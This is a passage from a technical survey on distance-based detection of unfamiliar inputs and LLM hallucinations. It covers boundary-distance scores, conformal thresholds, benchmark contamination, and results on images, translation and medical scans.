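A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the evidence. Some recent detectors check for hallucinations using distances that can be computed without a collection of training texts.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of each token as a classification with the whole vocabulary as classes. Each token c has a weight vector w_c, and the model's output for it is w_cᵀz + b_c. If ĉ is the token with the highest output, the distance from z to the boundary where c would overtake it is

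|(w_ĉ − w_c)ᵀz + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

Suppose two tokens have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no constants. The feature vector (3, 1) is 1.41 from the boundary between them, while (3, 2.9) is only 0.07 from it, so a small change to the second vector could alter the model's choice. The detector divides each distance to a boundary by the feature vector's distance from an estimated centre of the training features. It then averages the results over likely alternative tokens and over all tokens in the answer, and a small average suggests a hallucination.

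Finding the centre usually requires training data, but Liu, Pourreza and colleagues derive it from the model's weights, as the point where the outputs for all tokens are as equal as possible. When used in a related score, this estimate gave an AUROC of 66.1%, compared with 62.8% for an average computed from the task's training questions.

On one set of commonsense questions and two of mathematical problems, the boundary distance detected wrong answers from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters with AUROCs of 69.2%, 76.4% and 76.2%, compared with 63.2%, 69.6% and 72.9% for perplexity. Semantic entropy stayed below 65% on all three, perhaps because correct solutions can be reached in many different ways. As with the token distances, the boundary distance's advantage can shrink on TriviaQA's short answers. The boundary distance depends on how close other tokens come to being chosen, so it is better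 understood as a measure of confidence than of unfamiliarity.

When a system answers from retrieved documents, the prompt can serve as the reference. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares the distribution of the prompt's token vectors with that of the answer's and treats a large distance as a sign that the answer departs from the documents. The method still uses labelled examples to choose which parts of the network to read. *D-Score* (2026) measures how many directions the token vectors of a single text spread over, and needs neither a reference set nor a trained classifier.

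High scores for embedding-distance methods may overstate how much they add to what a model's outputs already provide. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from a model's outputs into one strong baseline, then added the model's hidden states, the feature vectors inside the network. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.4 points on open-ended questions and 3.9 points on multiple-choice questions. The result concerns hidden states in general rather than distances, but it suggests comparing a new distance score with a strong output-based detector as well as with perplexity.

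### Unfamiliar prompts and unknown answers

A language model can answer familiar questions incorrectly and unfamiliar ones correctly, so embedding distance doesn't always indicate whether the model should abstain.

Embedding distance may not separate a question about who wrote a famous novel from one about who wrote an obscure pamphlet, because the two can have the same form and almost the same words. The distance of the answer may not help either, since an invented name looks much like a real one. The limitation is even clearer when facts change. If a country changes its prime minister, a fixed model still computes the same features for a question about who holds the office, so any distance computed from those features stays the same even though the model's answer has become wrong.

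*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example gives a dog's dose of medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. To make several of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. The remaining questions are still of a familiar kind, but nobody could answer them.

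The tested models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, often answered unanswerable questions. How often they abstained varied by dataset, from almost always on one set of questions with no known answer to almost never on the unanswerable questions in a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training, and sometimes invented the missing information.

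These tests measured whether models abstain in their own words, so they do not show how well a distance detector would do on the same questions. Such a detector might flag some of the shortened problems because they are short, since averaged features can encode length, but then it would probably also flag short problems that are complete.

The translation results show the opposite error. The relative distance identified news from another year's test as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 79.8%, but the model translated these texts well. Their average BLEURT score was 0.731, compared with 0.674 for held-out texts from the training source. Their score on BLEU, an older measure, was slightly lower, at 39.8 compared with 41.8. By either measure, a system that withheld translations of these texts because they were unfamiliar would have discarded many good ones.

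A model's own abstentions are also unreliable examples of what it doesn't know. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions and added "Unknown" as a third option, although every question had a definite answer. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect.

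When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about a third of the answers. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty, but a detector trained to predict abstentions would also learn to reject questions that the model can answer.

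## How reliable the detectors are as grounds for abstaining

The share of abstentions that are justified depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, as well as on the detector. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them unfamiliar, and abstains on every input its detector flags. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and the FPR95 is 21%, the outcome is as follows.

| Inputs | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
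|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Only 79 of the 574 flags, or about 14%, are right, so anyone who reviews them will see about six familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one. The detector still reduces the share of unfamiliar inputs among the answered ones from 1% to 0.2%. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar instead of 1%, about 64% of the flags would be right.

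An FPR95 of 21% is a good result for near OOD. Müller and Hein's best reported result on NINCO is 18.4%, using unit-length features. At the 58.2% they measured for the plain distance on SwinV2-B, only about 8% of the flags would be correct.

### Thresholds with a guarantee on false alarms

A threshold that accepts 95% of a held-out sample may accept more or fewer of the familiar inputs that arrive later. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to make the promise exact. The developer scores n familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector. For a new input x, the conformal p-value is

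p(x) = (1 + m)/(n + 1),

where m is the number of these calibration inputs that lie at least as far out as x. The detector flags x if p(x) is at most 0.05.

Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs and three of them lie farther out than x. The p-value is 4/100 = 0.04, so the detector flags x. If x is familiar, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 distances, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest and being flagged. This argument holds for any score and any distribution of features, whereas the chi-squared threshold is valid only for Gaussian classes.

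The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and later familiar inputs to come from the same source. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the guarantee lapses until someone collects calibration scans from it.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs, the false alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so an unlucky developer might get 9%. With 9,999, the standard deviation drops to about 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of developers, say 90%, but these catch fewer outliers.

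Conformal p-values can also limit the share of flags that are wrong, which was the problem in the opening example. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of N inputs and flags the k smallest, choosing the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/N. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the share of familiar inputs among the flags at or below α on average. But each flag needs much stronger evidence. To flag 80 of 10,000 inputs with α = 10%, every flagged input needs a p-value of at most 0.0008. The detector would have to accept about 99.9% of familiar inputs, and would probably miss many of the 79 unfamiliar inputs it caught before.

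None of these guarantees limits how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses. A detector that scored inputs at random would also satisfy the guarantees, yet it would accept 95% of unfamiliar inputs at the usual threshold.

### No detector is best everywhere

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5 and found no overall winner, so a developer who can't guarantee the detection rate can't simply choose the method with the best record either. The table gives AUROC in percent for four scores, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ASH removes a network's weaker activations and rescales the rest before computing a score from the outputs.

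| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| kNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH is the best of the four methods on ImageNet but by far the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, kNN is better than softmax confidence at detecting far OOD inputs but worse at detecting near OOD inputs. The ImageNet figures for kNN are eight to ten points lower than Rajasekaran and colleagues reported for the same type of network, so even one method's results vary between test set-ups.

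The ranking also changes with the backbone. ASH and ReAct, the two strongest of these methods on the ResNet-50, lost much of their advantage on two transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better on the transformers. *CORE* (2026) likewise found that feature-based scores differ more between convolutional networks and transformers than any other group of scores.

To find a pattern in these changes, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a convolutional network and a fine-tuned ViT, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other sets of familiar images. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space. On the convolutional network, scores computed from the outputs, such as the energy score, did best on the near datasets. Scores that use the geometry of the features, including NNGuide, became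 more competitive on the mid and far datasets. On the ViT, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

Unit-length scaling improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% of those on the ViT, but the scaled distance was rarely among the best scores. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, the scaled distance was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other. This fits its strong results on Müller and Hein's 44 networks and suggests that its advantage is specific to large ImageNet models.

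Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's method for predicting which detectors will work well from the training features was also less useful beyond small convolutional networks. On the ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the method's shortlist. For now, a developer has to test several detectors on the network they plan to use.

### Faults in the tests

Such a test can mislead if its supposedly unfamiliar images contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. They found familiar objects in 59.5% of the images from Places (a set of scenes), 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-Hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 2.5% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist.

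Some of these objects were there because class names overlapped, as with the Places class for hayfields and the ImageNet class for hay. Others appeared by accident, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the texture class "striped".

Some test images labelled unfamiliar contain familiar objects. A detector is right to accept them, but the test counts this as an error. A detector that accepted 95% of images with familiar objects and rejected all others would still have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places and 40% on SSB-Hard. The lowest FPR95 on SSB-Hard in Janiak and colleagues' comparison of backbones was 58.3%, so many of the errors counted there may have been correct acceptances.

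The error also lowers the scores of better detectors more. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it. A ViT recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was marked wrong for accepting the image. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and was marked right for rejecting it. When they removed the contaminated images from Species, the ViT's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

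NINCO excludes any image that shows even part of a familiar object or whose content was in doubt. It also excludes whole classes, such as Sumatran orangutans, which ImageNet's orangutan class already covers. ImageNet-OOD, a later hand-checked set, is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Clean data also show failures on particular kinds of input that an average hides. The best detector in the NINCO study, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it took for bagels. A developer who expects a particular kind of unfamiliar input therefore needs results for that kind.

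The other common fault is tuning on the test outliers, as with the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance. Roady and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by tuning on random noise and using only the last layer. The same caution applies to networks trained on unfamiliar images as well. In OpenOOD v1.5, one such method had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, an AUROC of 88.30%, but its training outliers resembled one of the test sets. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.41%, lower than several methods trained without outliers.

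### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect guide to when a classifier should abstain. The classifier may correctly label a dog whose breed was missing from its training data, and it may mistake an ordinary cat for a dog.

To test how detectors handle changes in the style of familiar images, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, drawings and newly collected photographs of ImageNet classes to the familiar test data. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most methods, and from 76.02% to 60.79% for softmax confidence. The detectors scored many of the added images as unfamiliar, although their classes were familiar. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.18% to 54.35%, so abstaining on some of these images would have prevented errors.

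Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that if the aim is to prevent a model's errors, a test should measure those errors directly. They rank inputs from most to least trusted and compute the error rate among the accepted inputs at every possible threshold. The average of these rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a score ranks four answers and only the third is wrong. The error rates after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the score had ranked the wrong answer last, the average would be 0.063.

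The table gives this average in errors per 1,000 accepted answers, for ViTs pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The second row uses a network that sorts images into 20 broad groups and was not trained on some members of each group. The last three rows count every answer to an unfamiliar image as wrong and exclude familiar images that the network misclassified.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
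|---|---|---|
| New images of familiar classes | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New members of familiar groups | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 238 | 219 |
| TinyImageNet classes | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The distance does worse than softmax confidence wherever the network could have given a correct answer. It does better on two of the three sets of new classes, but this advantage isn't reliable. On photographs from wildlife cameras, softmax confidence also did better on new animals, with 267 errors compared with 360 for the distance.

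Rounding can reverse such comparisons. Softmax confidence is often so close to 1 that it is rounded to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit numbers, and those answers can no longer be ranked against each other. For the ViT trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had 3.48 errors per 1,000 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis distance had 1.48, so it would have looked better than softmax confidence only because of the rounding.

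Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier confirmed the main result with more scores. Scores based on softmax probabilities were the best at ranking a classifier's errors on familiar images, on both the convolutional network and the ViT. A system can handle both problems by using distance to reject unfamiliar inputs and confidence to judge the remaining answers, as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does. Language models need a similar split, because detecting an unfamiliar prompt is different from detecting a question whose answer the model doesn't know.

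### Chest X-rays and liver tissue

Tests on medical images show how much the detectors' reliability depends on the application. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays without pacemakers or other devices, then used X-rays with pacemakers as the unfamiliar scans. In a second test, they trained the network on men's scans and used women's scans as the unfamiliar ones. They measured the Mahalanobis distance after each operation in the network, such as a convolution. The table gives AUROC in percent.

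| Score | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Sum over all layers | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| Sum without the last layer | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Best single layer for each task | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The last layer, the usual choice, was barely better than chance. The best position was after the 51st operation for detecting pacemakers and after the 44th for detecting women's scans, so no single layer was best for both. Tests with artificial marks on the scans showed the same problem, since layer weights that suited grey squares made white rings harder to detect, and weights that suited white rings made grey squares harder to detect.

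Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore suggest running four detectors at different depths and flagging a scan if any of them flags it. For both tasks together, this correctly classified 71.4% of scans, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar ones, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. But they chose the thresholds using the unfamiliar scans, so the figure is an upper limit. More detectors also mean more false alarms, since four detectors that each flag 5% of familiar scans could together flag up to 20%.

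These results show whether the detector flagged a change in the scans, but not whether the network made errors on them. A pacemaker might cause errors, but a scan being from a woman is a reason to abstain only if the network is less accurate on women.

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result in a study of drug side effects in mouse livers. The researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 to label every pixel of a tissue image as healthy or as one of several known abnormalities. The detector scales the features to unit length, measures their Mahalanobis distance to the average of the predicted class, and marks the pixel as an unknown abnormality if the distance exceeds that class's threshold. To test the detector, the researchers withheld two categories from training: dying single cells, and faults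 from staining or processing.

The system labelled 0.16% of abnormal tissue as healthy, averaged over the types of abnormality, and 0.35% of healthy tissue as abnormal. In the withheld categories, it labelled 0.11% of tissue as healthy, while the same system using softmax confidence labelled 30% as healthy. At these rates, about 74% of the pixels flagged as abnormal would actually be abnormal even if only 1% of the tissue were.

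Part of the success comes from how the study counts errors. It counts an abnormality as found even if the system gives it the wrong name, because a pathologist will look at it anyway. The separate thresholds affect which name the system gives. Compared with one threshold for all classes, they lowered the share of known abnormalities that the system marked as unknown from 28.08% to 3.64%, but raised the share of withheld abnormalities that it took for known ones from 0.69% to 10.51%.

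Graf and colleagues also report false alarms on healthy tissue that stores little glycogen, a form of sugar. Such tissue is rare in the training images and looks denser and darker, so it is unusual without being diseased. The study covers only mouse livers and two withheld categories, and it does not measure whether the system saves pathologists time.

### Limits that more familiar data may not remove

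The liver system was trained on labelled examples of many abnormalities. Feature collapse can be severe when a model has fewer classes to tell apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

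They also estimated how much of the error comes from the features rather than the score. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two on the hardest dataset. A more flexible classifier might do better, so this isn't a strict limit, but a distance score computed without the unfamiliar images is unlikely to come close to the linear classifier's performance.

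Much of the remaining error came from the score. Using only the directions that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But with one ViT, the directions that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues conclude that distance measures something other than whether an input comes from a new source, and that no simple fix exists. Their dog example is extreme because the network was trained on only three classes, and Fort and colleagues' results show that broad pretraining can help a lot.

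Pretraining does not remove the risk of attack, and Zhang and colleagues warn that deliberately altered inputs easily defeat existing detectors.

Any useful detector has to accept some region of the input space, so it will miss unfamiliar inputs that fall inside that region. Without assumptions about what unfamiliar data look like, no detector can succeed on all of it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024; shorter version 2022), Fang, Li and Liu study when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs that it has never seen. They derive a condition that any learnable case must meet and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. Some practical problems don't meet the conditions of these proofs, they note, so detection may still be learnable there.

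Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that whether OOD detection is learnable also depends on the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples that is enough for every distribution under consideration. Non-uniform learnability is weaker because it lets that number depend on the distribution, and it makes several of the impossible cases possible. In such a case, a developer knows that some finite amount of data is enough but may not be able to tell in advance how much.
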